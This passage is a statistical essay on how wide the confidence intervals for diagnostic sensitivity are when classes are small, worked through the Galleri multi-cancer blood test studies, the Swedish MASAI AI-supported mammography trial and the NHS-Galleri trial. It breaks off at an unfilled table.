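The advice to use 75 to 100 test cases works for a classifier with a sensitivity of about 95%, where it gives an interval about 10 points wide. At 90%, that is too few. Beleites and colleagues themselves found the interval for 90 correct out of 100 white blood cells too wide for a practical judgement, and by their standard the test needs 141 cells. For a hard class such as BT-20, with a sensitivity of 75%, an interval 10 points wide takes about 285 cases. When two classifiers are tested on separate cells, 100 cases each are just enough to tell 75% from 90%, a larger improvement than most that researchers in the field report.

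The advice is easier to defend as a starting point, which is partly how Beleites and colleagues mean it. A first test on 75 to 100 cases gives a rough estimate of the sensitivity, and the laboratory can then calculate how many more cases it needs. Those cases still have to be independent. For the blood cells, that would mean 75 to 100 donors, and as many separate cultures of each tumour line, where the laboratory had five.

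## A blood test for more than fifty cancers: sensitivity type by type

The blood cell classifier had five classes of similar size. Galleri, a blood test made by the US company GRAIL, covers dozens of types of cancer, and the results for each type come from between 1 and 524 patients. The Galleri website advertises that the test "can detect 50+ cancer types".

Much of the evidence for that claim comes from *Clinical validation of a targeted methylation-based multi-cancer early detection test* (2021), which reports the third and last part of a large study called the Circulating Cell-free Genome Atlas. This part included 2,823 people with cancer and 1,254 without. The test gave a positive result for 1,453 of the people with cancer, a sensitivity of 51.5% with a 95% interval from 49.6% to 53.3%. Specificity was 99.5%, which matches 6 false alarms among the 1,254 people without cancer. Both figures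 are precise because their denominators are large, but most of the sensitivities for single types of cancer have much smaller denominators and are not precise.

### How the test works and who took part

Dying cells and tumour cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The DNA carries chemical tags called methyl groups, whose pattern differs between tissues and between healthy and cancerous cells. *Sensitive and specific multi-cancer detection and localization using methylation signatures*, by Liu, Oxnard and colleagues, describes the version of the test from the second part of the study. The laboratory treats the DNA with bisulfite, a chemical that lets a sequencing machine detect the tags, and reads fragments from more than 100,000 informative regions. Software then compares the fragments with patterns typical of each type of cancer. One logistic regression uses the result to classify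 the sample as cancer or not, and another predicts which organ the cancer came from.

GRAIL refined the test for the third part. It set the threshold for "yes" to target a specificity of 99.4% and froze the classifier before the analysis, according to Klein, Richards and colleagues in *Detecting Cancer Signal Across Multiple Cancers With One Blood Draw*. Sensitivity depends only on the yes or no, so a patient with anal cancer still counts as detected if the test finds a signal but attributes it to the cervix.

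GRAIL's *The Circulating Cell-free Genome Atlas Study (CCGA)* required patients to have either a recent cancer diagnosis or a strong suspicion of cancer with a biopsy or operation planned within six weeks, and not to have started treatment. They were therefore not people who came for screening. Between 2016 and 2019, 142 sites in North America enrolled 8,584 people with cancer and 6,670 without. The NHS-Galleri trial in England later addressed the separate question of how the test performs in people with no symptoms.

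### Why the classes are so uneven

Breast, prostate and lung cancer are among the most common cancers in North America, and they account for 1,348 of the study's 2,823 patients, nearly half. Adrenal cortical carcinoma affects one or two people in a million each year, and only one patient in the study had it.

But class sizes depend on more than incidence. Bladder cancer is many times as common as anal cancer, yet the study had 23 patients with bladder cancer and 22 with anal cancer. Liu and colleagues explain that GRAIL selected the samples for each part of the study to match a distribution of cancer types fixed in advance. The study also excluded anyone who had already had more of their tumour removed than the diagnosis required, which may be why it had only 13 patients with melanoma, a common cancer that minor surgery often cures.

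The number of patients in each type also depends on how finely the types are divided. The study used 24 named classes and a class called "other". In *Detection of Cancer Signal for over 50 AJCC Cancer Types*, Yimer, Tang and colleagues sorted the same patients again into the finer types of the American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC) staging manual. The 30 patients with sarcoma, a cancer of bone or soft tissue, fall into eight types with between 1 and 11 patients each, while all 174 patients in the lymphoma class remain in a single type.

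The table shows a selection of the results, with the 95% intervals that Yimer and colleagues published.

| Cancer | Positive tests | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 160 of 524 | 30.5% | 26.7–34.6% |
| Prostate | 47 of 420 | 11.2% | 8.5–14.6% |
| Lung | 302 of 404 | 74.8% | 70.3–78.7% |
| Pancreas | 113 of 135 | 83.7% | 76.6–89.0% |
| Liver and bile duct | 43 of 46 | 93.5% | 82.5–97.8% |
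| Oropharynx (not caused by HPV) and hypopharynx | 23 of 23 | 100% | 85.7–100% |
| Anus | 18 of 22 | 81.8% | 61.5–92.7% |
| Thyroid | 0 of 14 | 0% | 0–21.5% |
| Urothelial tract (renal pelvis and ureter) | 8 of 10 | 80.0% | 49.0–94.3% |
| Adrenal cortex | 1 of 1 | 100% | 5.1–100% |

The sensitivities for cancers of the pancreas, anus and urothelial tract are within four percentage points of each other, but their intervals are 12, 31 and 45 points wide. The urothelial tract data are consistent with a test that misses anywhere from a twentieth to half of these cancers.

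### What "more than 50 types" counts

Yimer and colleagues counted an AJCC cancer type as detected if at least one patient with it tested positive. By that rule, their results include 51 detected types. Five of these had only one patient in the study: bone cancer, gastrointestinal stromal tumour, adrenal cortical carcinoma, penile cancer and gestational trophoblastic neoplasm, a tumour that grows from the tissue of a pregnancy. Another five each had two to four patients, one of whom tested positive. Of the 51 types, 27 had fewer than ten patients, and only nine had at least 75, the number Beleites and colleagues suggest as a starting point. Yimer and colleagues do mention that some cancers had "limited representation".

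A single positive result is still evidence that the test can detect a type of cancer, because the test gives a false alarm for only about one in 200 people without cancer. If it could not detect adrenal cancer at all, the one patient would have had about a 0.5% chance of testing positive. So most of the 51 types very probably can produce a signal. But one patient is too few to tell whether the test would find 10% of such cancers or 90%, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on it.

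The number of cancer types detected also depends on how the study groups cancers and how many patients it enrolls, which are unrelated to the test's quality. The test detected 23 of the study's own 24 classes, all except thyroid. Splitting head and neck cancer into six types and sarcoma into eight adds twelve to the count. Testing more patients would probably add other types. If the test finds 5% of cancers of some type, a study with one patient has a 5% chance of counting that type as detected, and a study with 20 patients has a 64% chance. The seven AJCC types with no positive test all had 13 patients or fewer.

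### When the test finds none, or all

Results of 0% and 100% need special care because the Wald interval shrinks to a single point. For thyroid cancer it would run from 0% to 0%, even though 14 patients are too few to show that the test never detects the disease.

A simple calculation gives a better answer. If the true sensitivity is p, the test misses one patient with probability 1 − p and all n patients with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with n misses is the one at which this happens in 5% of studies:

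(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For thyroid cancer, it gives an upper limit of 3/14, or 21.4%, while solving the first equation exactly gives 19.3%. The rule always overestimates the limit, because −ln(1 − p) is larger than p, and the error shrinks as n grows.

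The rule gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at one end. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% at each end, which raises the 3 in the rule to 3.69 (Agresti and Coull, 1998, *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*). For 14 patients with no detections, the exact two-sided upper limit is 23.2%. The published 21.5% comes from the Wilson formula, which simplifies to z²/(n + z²) when there are no detections and gives 3.84/17.84 for these patients.

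The same reasoning works in reverse when every test is positive. All 23 patients with cancer of the oropharynx or hypopharynx tested positive, so the rule of three puts the lower limit for sensitivity at 1 − 3/23, or 87.0%. The exact limit is the 23rd root of 0.05, or 87.8%. The approximation fails with very few patients. All three patients with cancer of the nasopharynx, the space behind the nose, tested positive, and the rule gives a lower limit of 1 − 3/3, or zero, although the exact limit is 37%. Turpin, Patin and colleagues propose replacement formulas that stay closer to the exact limit in *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*.

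Thyroid and prostate cancer show why the upper limit matters. Thyroid cancer counts as undetected because the test missed all 14 cases, while prostate cancer counts as detected, with a sensitivity of 11.2%. But if the test's sensitivity for thyroid cancer were also 11.2%, it would miss all 14 cases in 19% of studies. These data are therefore consistent with both a test that never finds thyroid cancer and one that finds it as often as prostate cancer. To show with 95% confidence that the sensitivity for thyroid cancer is below 1%, a study would need to test 299 patients with the disease and detect none of them.

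### An odd interval for one patient

Klein and colleagues describe the intervals in the third study as Wilson intervals. For one positive test out of one, the plain Wilson formula gives 20.7% to 100%, but Yimer and colleagues report 5.1% to 100%.

The difference comes from a correction that Agresti and Coull suggest. The Wilson interval covers the true value too rarely when that value is in either of two narrow regions near 0 and 1. They trace this to the interval's lower limit when exactly one case is positive and its upper limit when all but one are. Their correction replaces that lower limit with −ln(0.95)/n, which for n = 1 is 0.051, the 5.1% in the table. A mirror-image formula replaces the upper limit.

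The correction matters when a study has only one patient. Suppose the true sensitivity is 20%. The patient tests negative in 80% of studies, and the plain Wilson interval then runs from 0% to 79.3%, which includes the true value. In the other 20% of studies the patient tests positive, and the interval starts at 20.7%, just above the true value. The coverage is therefore 80% instead of 95%. If the interval after a positive test starts at 5.1% instead, it includes the true value in this case too.

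*R/binconf.s*, part of a widely used package for the statistics program R, automatically applies the correction whenever a user requests a Wilson interval. *Binomial confidence limit* (2023) shows that for one positive case out of two, this package returns 2.6% to 97.4%, while two others return 9.5% to 90.5%. Yimer and colleagues also give 2.6% to 97.4% for cancers of the nasal cavity, where the test detected one of two. Their other intervals with a single positive or a single negative test fit the correction too. They do not name their software, but *R/binconf.s* reproduces their figures. A reader who recalculated those intervals from the textbook formula would wrongly suspect an error.

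### Reading 24 intervals at once

Each interval in the table has a 95% chance of capturing the true sensitivity, but a reader who goes through all 24 classes relies on all the intervals being right. The classes consist of different patients, so their chance errors are close to independent, and the probability that all 24 intervals capture their true values is about 0.95²⁴, or 29%. That leaves about a 71% chance that at least one interval misses. On average 1.2 of them do, and readers can't tell from the results which ones.

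The cancer types with the highest and lowest measured sensitivity are the ones most likely to mislead. Suppose a study includes ten types of cancer with ten patients each, and the test's true sensitivity is 80% for every type. There is a 68% chance that the test detects all ten cases of at least one type, and a 72% chance that it detects six or fewer cases of at least one type. A reader would then think the test works better for some cancers than for others, although its true sensitivity is the same for all ten.

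In the real results, extreme sensitivities come mostly from cancer types with few patients, because a small class can reach 0% or 100% by luck. Among the AJCC types, 14 have a sensitivity of 100%, and 12 of those have three patients or fewer. No type with more than 23 patients has a sensitivity of 0% or 100%.

The Bonferroni correction is the simplest way to keep the chance that any of the 24 intervals misses at or below 5%. That chance cannot exceed the sum of the intervals' separate chances of missing, even when the errors are related, so each interval can have a 0.05/24, or about 0.2%, chance of missing. Each then needs a confidence level of 99.8%, which raises the factor from 1.96 to 3.08. The table shows Wilson intervals recalculated with that factor.

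| Cancer | Interval for this class alone | Interval corrected for 24 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | 26.7–34.6% | 24.7–37.0% |
| Pancreas | 76.6–89.0% | 71.8–91.2% |
| Anus | 61.5–92.7% | 49.0–95.5% |
| Urothelial tract | 49.0–94.3% | 33.9–96.9% |
| Thyroid | 0–21.5% | 0–40.4% |

For large classes, the corrected intervals are about 57% wider, and returning them to their old width would take about two and a half times as many patients. Even with the wider intervals, chance can't plausibly explain the large differences, such as the test finding pancreatic cancer far more often than breast cancer. But the intervals are too wide to rank the better classes. Eight classes, from urothelial tract to head and neck, have sensitivities between 80% and 86%, and these results are consistent with a single sensitivity of about 83% for all eight.

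Whether to apply the correction depends on the question. A doctor who wanted to know about anal cancer before seeing any results can use the ordinary interval, since the other 23 classes are irrelevant to that question. Someone who picks the most impressive cancer from the table needs the correction, because choosing that way favours lucky results.

### Merging types

The easiest way to get a larger denominator is to merge classes. Merging all the cancer types gives the headline sensitivity of 51.5%, with an interval less than four points wide. But this figure is an average over a particular mix of cancers, and the interval does not account for changes in that mix. Without the breast and prostate cancers, the test's sensitivity for the remaining patients is 66.3%, far outside that interval.

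Klein and colleagues report that sensitivity changes with the group of cancers counted. It is 76.3% for 12 cancers that GRAIL chose in advance, which together cause about two-thirds of US cancer deaths. It is 63.9% for cancers found through symptoms and 18.0% for those found by screening, a gap they attribute mainly to the many early-stage breast and prostate cancers in the screened group. Sensitivity varies even more by stage, from 16.8% at stage I to 90.1% at stage IV. Liu and colleagues accept that the mix of types and stages affects pooled sensitivity, and they call reporting by type and stage "critical" for interpreting it.

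Smaller merged classes can also hide differences. The head and neck class has a sensitivity of 85.7%, but the test detected only 12 of 21 cancers of the larynx. If its true sensitivity for the larynx were 85.7%, a result that low would occur about once in 700 studies, so luck is an unlikely explanation, even allowing for the larynx having been picked out from six types. The pancreas class also combines 127 ordinary pancreatic cancers, of which the test found 87%, with 8 neuroendocrine tumours, of which it found 3. The class average of 84% is close to the sensitivity for ordinary pancreatic cancers but may be far off for neuroendocrine tumours.

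One argument for pooling cancer types is that a person having a screening test usually wants to know about any cancer, not one in particular. Liu and colleagues also argue that the test has a single false-positive rate for all cancers combined, so including another type adds detections without adding false alarms. In *MCD*, a presentation to advisers of the US Food and Drug Administration, Ofman (2023), then GRAIL's president, favoured judging such tests by their overall performance across cancer types in the intended population.

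At the same meeting, Putcha and Gutierrez (2023), in *Establishing the Clinical Validity and Utility of Multi-cancer Detection Tests*, argued for reporting both, because pooled figures can hide poor performance in particular cancers. They suggested levels of evidence, under which a company could make a full clinical claim only for cancers with statistically significant results of their own. They also asked whether to group cancers by the procedure that follows a positive test, such as a colonoscopy. This is a better reason to group cancers than similar names or neighbouring organs, because a doctor would take the same next step for each one, but the test's sensitivity may still differ between cancers in the group.

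According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2023), its advisers generally wanted the benefits and risks of false positives assessed cancer by cancer, because some follow-up procedures are much more invasive than others. They also named specificity for each cancer as an example of what a trial should plan to analyse. In *Prediagnostic evaluation of multicancer detection tests*, Baker and Etzioni likewise include false-positive rates for each cancer among their measures.

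The third study had about 6 false positives to divide among more than 20 possible organs, too few to estimate a reliable rate for each. If none of the 1,254 people received a false alarm pointing to the pancreas, the rule of three still gives an upper limit of 0.24% for that rate. For a cancer that affects one person in 10,000 a year, a rate that high would mean 24 false alarms for every true case.

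In September 2026, the FDA panel that had discussed such tests in 2023 voted on Galleri as a whole. The ten voting members all agreed that it is safe, split six to four on whether it is effective, and voted seven to two, with one abstention, that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The FDA does not have to follow the panel and had not yet made its decision.

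### Recruiting more patients with rare cancers

More patients would solve the problem, but the study would need thousands of them. At a sensitivity of 80%, an interval 10 points wide requires about 245 patients per type. That is nearly 5,900 patients for the 24 named classes, spread evenly, and about 12,500 for the 51 AJCC types, which is more than all the people with cancer in the three parts of the study. Recruiting in the same proportions as before would be impractical for the rarest types. The study had one adrenal cancer among 2,823 people with cancer, so finding 100 would take about 280,000 such people.

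A study could instead seek out rare cancers at specialist hospitals, but the patients there may differ from those elsewhere, particularly in how advanced their cancers are. Since sensitivity depends strongly on stage, 245 patients with an unrepresentative mix of stages would produce a narrow interval around the wrong value. Adding rare cancers also changes the mix of cancer types in the study, so the investigators would have to reweight the pooled sensitivity before applying it to a real population.

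In *Panel Questions* (2023), the FDA asked whether a minimum number of cases should be required for each cancer, and whether data from routine care could help validate the test for rare cancers. A strict minimum would keep companies from making unsupported claims, but it could delay any claim about the rarest cancers for many years. The panel accepted data from routine care in select situations, such as after a test is on the market, and recommended a registry of patients who take the test. A registry could collect cases of rare cancers over several years, but it would also need to record the cancers the test missed.

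### Borrowing strength across types

A hierarchical model is a compromise between merging the cancer types and treating each one alone. It assumes that the true sensitivities of the types come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the types together. It then moves each type's estimated sensitivity towards the overall average, by a lot if the type has few cases and hardly at all if it has many.

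The published counts are enough for a rough version. The sensitivities of the 24 classes average 58%. After subtracting the spread that chance alone would cause, their standard deviation is about 27 points. A beta distribution with this average and spread is roughly Beta(1.3, 1.0), and using it as the prior changes the estimate for a class with k positive tests out of n to

(k + 1.3)/(n + 2.3)

The estimate for breast cancer stays at 31%, while those for the other types move from 80% to 76% for urothelial tract cancer, from 0% to 8% for thyroid cancer, and from 100% to 70% for adrenal cancer. The new thyroid and adrenal estimates are more sensible than 0% and 100%, but the gain in precision is small. Because the types differ so much, data on the others add only as much information about a new type as 2.3 extra patients would, barely more than the uniform prior, which is worth 2. The 95% credible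 interval for adrenal cancer still runs from 20% to 99%.

Borrowing only from similar types would help more, but someone has to decide which types are similar. The bladder is an obvious match for the urothelial tract, because the same kind of tissue lines the renal pelvis, the ureters and the bladder. The test found 8 of 10 cancers in the renal pelvis and ureters and 8 of 23 in the bladder. A model that treated the two classes as similar would pull the 80% down towards 35%, while one that grouped the urothelial tract with the other high-scoring classes would leave it near 80%. If the two sensitivities were equal, a difference this large would arise by chance in about 2.5% of studies. That would normally count as evidence of a real difference, but it is weak evidence for a pair picked out of the 276 that 24 classes can form. Until a study includes more patients with urothelial tract cancers,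 the estimate for that class will depend largely on which types the model treats as similar.

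## Mammography with AI: 105,915 women and a few hundred cancers

Unlike the Galleri study, a screening programme examines mostly healthy people, so a screening trial needs a very large number of participants to include a few hundred with cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared reading mammograms with and without AI in 105,915 women, of whom 775 were known to have breast cancer by the end.

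Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups (95% interval 98.4% to 98.6%). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (76.4% to 84.2%) and 73.8% without it (68.9% to 78.3%).

### What the AI did

The women came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Once the images were ready, software randomly assigned each woman to the standard group or the AI group. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

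Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the program also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or more. Radiologists looked at the images first without the marks and then with them. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

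The radiologists made every decision. They recalled only 39% of the women the program flagged as extra high risk, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The 80.5% is therefore the sensitivity of a reading process that includes radiologists, a program and a rule for dividing the work. The sensitivity of Transpara alone could be higher or lower. The AI group also includes 368 women whose mammograms the program never scored, mostly because of software failures.

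Sixteen radiologists at a single unit read all the mammograms. The trial's confidence intervals account for chance in which women took part, but not for how much the results would change with other radiologists. In November 2026, England began a larger trial at 30 sites, according to The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Counting the cancers that screening missed

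A biopsy shows whether a recalled woman has cancer. Women whose mammograms look normal do not get biopsies, so a missed cancer stays unknown until it causes symptoms or another examination finds it. The investigators therefore had to wait to count interval cancers, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one.

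Some of these cancers were probably too small to see at screening, or not yet there. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. Here, "missed" covers all interval cancers, and sensitivity is the share of known cancers that screening found.

Readers can work out the denominators of the two sensitivities from the published rates. Gommers and colleagues give 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. For the 53,043 women screened with AI, only 82 interval cancers would give a rate that rounds to 1.55, since 81 gives 1.53 and 83 gives 1.56. For the 52,872 women screened without AI, only 93 would give a rate that rounds to 1.76. Hernström and colleagues had already published the numbers of cancers found at screening and of false positives.

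| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All known cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Women without known cancer | 52,623 | 52,517 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |

338/420 is 80.5% and 262/355 is 73.8%, matching the published percentages. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the same counts, 82 and 93.

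### One trial, two levels of precision

With AI, the standard error is 0.05 percentage points for specificity and 1.9 points for sensitivity, which is 37 times as large. Most of the difference comes from sample size, because the trial had 125 women without cancer for each woman with it, and the square root of 125 is about 11. The remaining factor of 3.3 comes from the square root of p(1 − p), which is smaller for the specificity of 98.5% than for the sensitivity of 80.5%.

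All the trial's confidence intervals are Clopper–Pearson intervals. For the AI group's 338 of 420, the Beta(338, 83) and Beta(339, 82) distributions give lower and upper limits of 76.4% and 84.2%. For 262 of 355, the limits are 68.9% and 78.3%. All four match the published limits. With this many cancers, the choice of interval hardly matters. The Wilson interval for the AI group is 76.4% to 84.0%.

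A more precise estimate would require a larger trial. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 2 percentage points either way takes about 1,540 cancers. At the AI group's rate of one known cancer per 126 women, reaching that number would require screening about 194,000 women in that group alone.

The two sensitivities differ by 6.7 percentage points. The formula for two independent groups gives this difference a standard error of 3.0 points, so it is 2.2 standard errors from zero. If the two processes were equally sensitive, the probability of a difference at least this large in either direction would be 0.028 (the p-value, by the normal approximation).

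The published p-value is 0.031. The small discrepancy disappears with Fisher's exact test, which the investigators had used for earlier comparisons in the trial. The test takes as given that there were 775 known cancers and that 175 of them were missed, and calculates how likely each split of the misses between the two groups would be if the two reading processes were equally good. On average, 94.8 of the misses would be among the AI group's 420 cancers, but the actual number was 82. The chance of 82 or fewer is 1.7%, and the chance of a result at least as unlikely in the other direction, 108 or more, is 1.4%, for a total of 3.1%.

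This is reasonable evidence that sensitivity improved, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 12.6 points.

### A denominator that depends on the test

Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the AI group had 65 more known cases. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 2% of trials. More likely, the AI-supported process found cancers that would otherwise have been detected only after the two years of follow-up, or never.

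Such cancers raise sensitivity even if the number of missed cancers stays the same. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the 6.7-point gain therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening, and one-third from fewer interval cancers.

Finding a dangerous cancer years earlier could save a life, but finding one that would never have caused harm is overdiagnosis, which leads to needless treatment. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial's endpoints included neither overdiagnosis nor breast cancer deaths. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that the investigators plan to follow the women into the next screening round. If the AI mostly brought diagnoses forward, the AI group should have fewer cancers left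 to find in that round.

### Absolute and relative precision

The rate of interval cancers avoids this problem because its denominator is all the women in the group. It also looks extremely precise. With AI, the rate is 1.55 per 1,000, with an interval from 1.23 to 1.92, which is only 0.07 percentage points wide. Without AI, the rate is 1.76 per 1,000, with an interval from 1.42 to 2.15. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

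Relative to the rates themselves, however, these intervals are wide. The upper end of the interval with AI is more than half as large again as the lower end. Dividing the standard error of a ratio by the ratio itself gives the relative standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√k

The approximation holds when p is small. Here the events counted by k are interval cancers. With 82 of them, the relative standard error is about 11%, whether they occurred among 53,000 women or 5 million.

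The same thing happens when comparing the groups. The rate with AI divided by the rate without it is 0.88, a reduction of 12%. For an interval, one takes the logarithm of this ratio, because logarithms turn a ratio into a difference. Its standard error is

√(1/82 − 1/53,043 + 1/93 − 1/52,872) = 0.151

The terms for the interval cancers are about 0.012 and 0.011, and those for the women are about 0.00002 each. The logarithm of 0.88 is −0.129, and going 1.96 standard errors either way gives −0.426 and 0.168. Converting these back into ratios gives 0.65 and 1.18, the limits that Gommers and colleagues report. A trial with ten times as many healthy women and the same 175 interval cancers would have given a much narrower interval for the absolute difference, but almost the same interval for the ratio.

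A woman deciding whether to attend screening might care more about the absolute difference, which is one fewer interval cancer per 4,700 women. The ratio is more useful for judging whether one reading process misses fewer cancers than the other, and the trial has only 175 interval cancers from which to estimate it.

A table in Allegretto's article also gives the wrong denominator for invasive interval cancers. It labels the 75 and 89 cases as "per 1,000 women", but they are totals for each group of about 53,000 women. As rates, they would mean that about one woman in 13 or one in 11 developed an invasive cancer soon after a clear mammogram.

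### What the 20% margin allows

The AI-supported process reduced the number of readings by 44%. Because of that saving, Lång and colleagues decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading. This limit is called a non-inferiority margin, and a trial meets it if the whole confidence interval lies on the acceptable side. Here the upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancers had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18.

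The trial passed narrowly. With 83 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper limit would have been just under 1.20. With 84, it would have been 1.21, above the margin, and the trial would have failed.

This result makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading leads to more than 20% extra interval cancers. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. Whether 18% more would be tolerable is a judgement about radiologists' time and women's health, which no calculation can settle. With a margin of 10%, the same result would count as a failure.

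Lång and colleagues expected 100,000 women to give the trial at least 80% power. With about 90 interval cancers per group, it has that much power only if the AI-supported process prevents nearly a quarter of interval cancers. If the process made no difference, fewer than one trial in four would meet the margin, and reaching 80% power would take about 470 interval cancers per group, or more than half a million women. Failing to meet the margin would therefore have been poor evidence that the AI did harm.

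*Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), the trial's public registration, also set a criterion for superiority, which required the AI-supported process to have a statistically and clinically significantly lower interval-cancer rate. The process did not meet this criterion, because the confidence interval for the ratio includes 1 and the p-value is 0.41.

Many accounts nevertheless present the 12% reduction as a finding. Lund University lists it first among the results, and a radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls it a clinically relevant improvement without mentioning the confidence interval. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, correctly describes it as nonsignificant. Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial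 "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Hall, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, 2026). If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have 80% power to detect it.

The reductions look more impressive for the cancers that matter most. The intervals below come from the same formula as before.

| Interval cancers | With AI | Without AI | Ratio | 95% interval |
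|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 | 0.65–1.18 |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 | 0.62–1.14 |
| Larger than 20 mm | 38 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.52–1.21 |
| Subtypes with a poorer prognosis | 43 | 59 | 0.73 | 0.49–1.08 |

AI did better in every row, but many of the same women appear in several rows, so these aren't four separate pieces of evidence. Gommers and colleagues call the comparisons descriptive, which seems right.

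### "No difference" among 124 in-situ cancers

Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Subtracting the invasive interval cancers from the totals leaves 7 in-situ interval cancers with AI and 4 without. The resulting in-situ sensitivities match those Allegretto reports. The confidence intervals for the differences combine the Wilson intervals of the two groups.

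| Type | With AI | Without AI | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 270 of 345 (78.3%) | 217 of 306 (70.9%) | +7.3 | +0.7 to +14.0 |
| In situ | 68 of 75 (90.7%) | 45 of 49 (91.8%) | −1.2 | −11.2 to +10.8 |

These results do not establish that the AI helps with invasive cancers but not with in-situ ones. The interval for in-situ cancers includes a gain of 7.3 points, the same as that seen for invasive cancers, and also a loss of that size. The right test compares the two differences, +7.3 points for invasive cancers and −1.2 for in-situ ones. If the AI had the same effect on both types, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance in about one trial in six.

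With so few cases, a trial is likely to find "no significant difference" whether or not the AI changes sensitivity. If the AI raised sensitivity for in-situ cancer from 85% to 92%, a trial with 49 such cancers in one group and 75 in the other would detect the improvement only about one time in five.

More cases would not entirely solve the problem. In-situ cancers seldom cause symptoms, so those that screening misses are rarely found within two years and hardly ever counted in the denominator. Sensitivity for these cancers therefore looks high however the mammograms are read. Screening found 68 in-situ cancers in the AI group and 45 in the standard group, an increase of about half, with an interval from 3% to 119%. Sensitivity did not reflect this increase because the extra cancers were added to both the numerator and the denominator.

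The same caution applies to reassuring results. Hernström and colleagues state that AI did not increase the detection of low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the type most likely to involve overdiagnosis. Each group had 3 cases, which gives a ratio of 1.0 with an interval from about 0.2 to 5, so six cases are too few to rule out a large increase. For invasive lobular cancer, 31 cases were detected in the AI group and 40 in the control group, a ratio of 0.77 with an interval from 0.48 to 1.23. This is compatible with no effect, but also with AI finding only half as many of these cancers. Hernström and colleagues mention a Spanish study with a similar pattern, also based on small numbers.

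Small subgroups can also make a gain look large. Hall highlights women with extremely dense breasts, whose tissue makes tumours hard to see on a mammogram. Sensitivity for these women was 71.1% with AI and 60% without. Detecting a true gain of that size with 80% power takes about 280 cancers in each arm of the trial, all in women with extremely dense breasts. The whole trial had 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other, across all breast densities.

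Splitting the trial by time raises the same difficulty. In the first 80,020 women analysed, screening found 244 cancers with AI and 203 without, an increase of 20%. Over the whole trial the increase was 29%, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have learned to work with the program. Subtracting the earlier counts leaves 94 cancers with AI and 59 without for the rest of the trial, an increase of 57%. But chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the one from 20% to 57%, in either direction, in about one trial in six.

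## Predictive value in the NHS-Galleri screening trial

The positive predictive value of a cancer test is the chance that someone with a positive result has cancer. The NHS-Galleri trial measured it for the Galleri blood test in 142,250 people in England. They were aged 50 to 77 when invited, had no recent history of cancer and were not being investigated for it.

Participants gave blood up to three times, about a year apart. The laboratory tested the samples from a randomly chosen half, 71,122 people, and stored the rest. Anyone with a positive result went to an NHS urgent clinic for suspected cancer, and the national cancer registry supplied the diagnoses. Gibbs (2026) reports in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* that the first full results were presented in May 2026 and two journal papers followed in September. Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues (2026) report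 in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* that the trial missed its primary aim of reducing stage III and IV cancers of 12 selected types, with a rate ratio of 1.03 and a 95% interval from 0.92 to 1.14.

### Three denominators from one trial

The accuracy results come from Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*. They count a positive result as true if the registry recorded a new cancer within about 12 months of the blood sample. Adding up the three rounds gives this confusion matrix:

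| | Cancer within 12 months | No cancer within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 937 | 864 | 1,801 |
| Negative test | 2,114 | 193,231 | 195,345 |
| Total | 3,051 | 194,095 | 197,146 |

The next table gives the Wilson interval for each ratio.

| Ratio | Count | Value | 95% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
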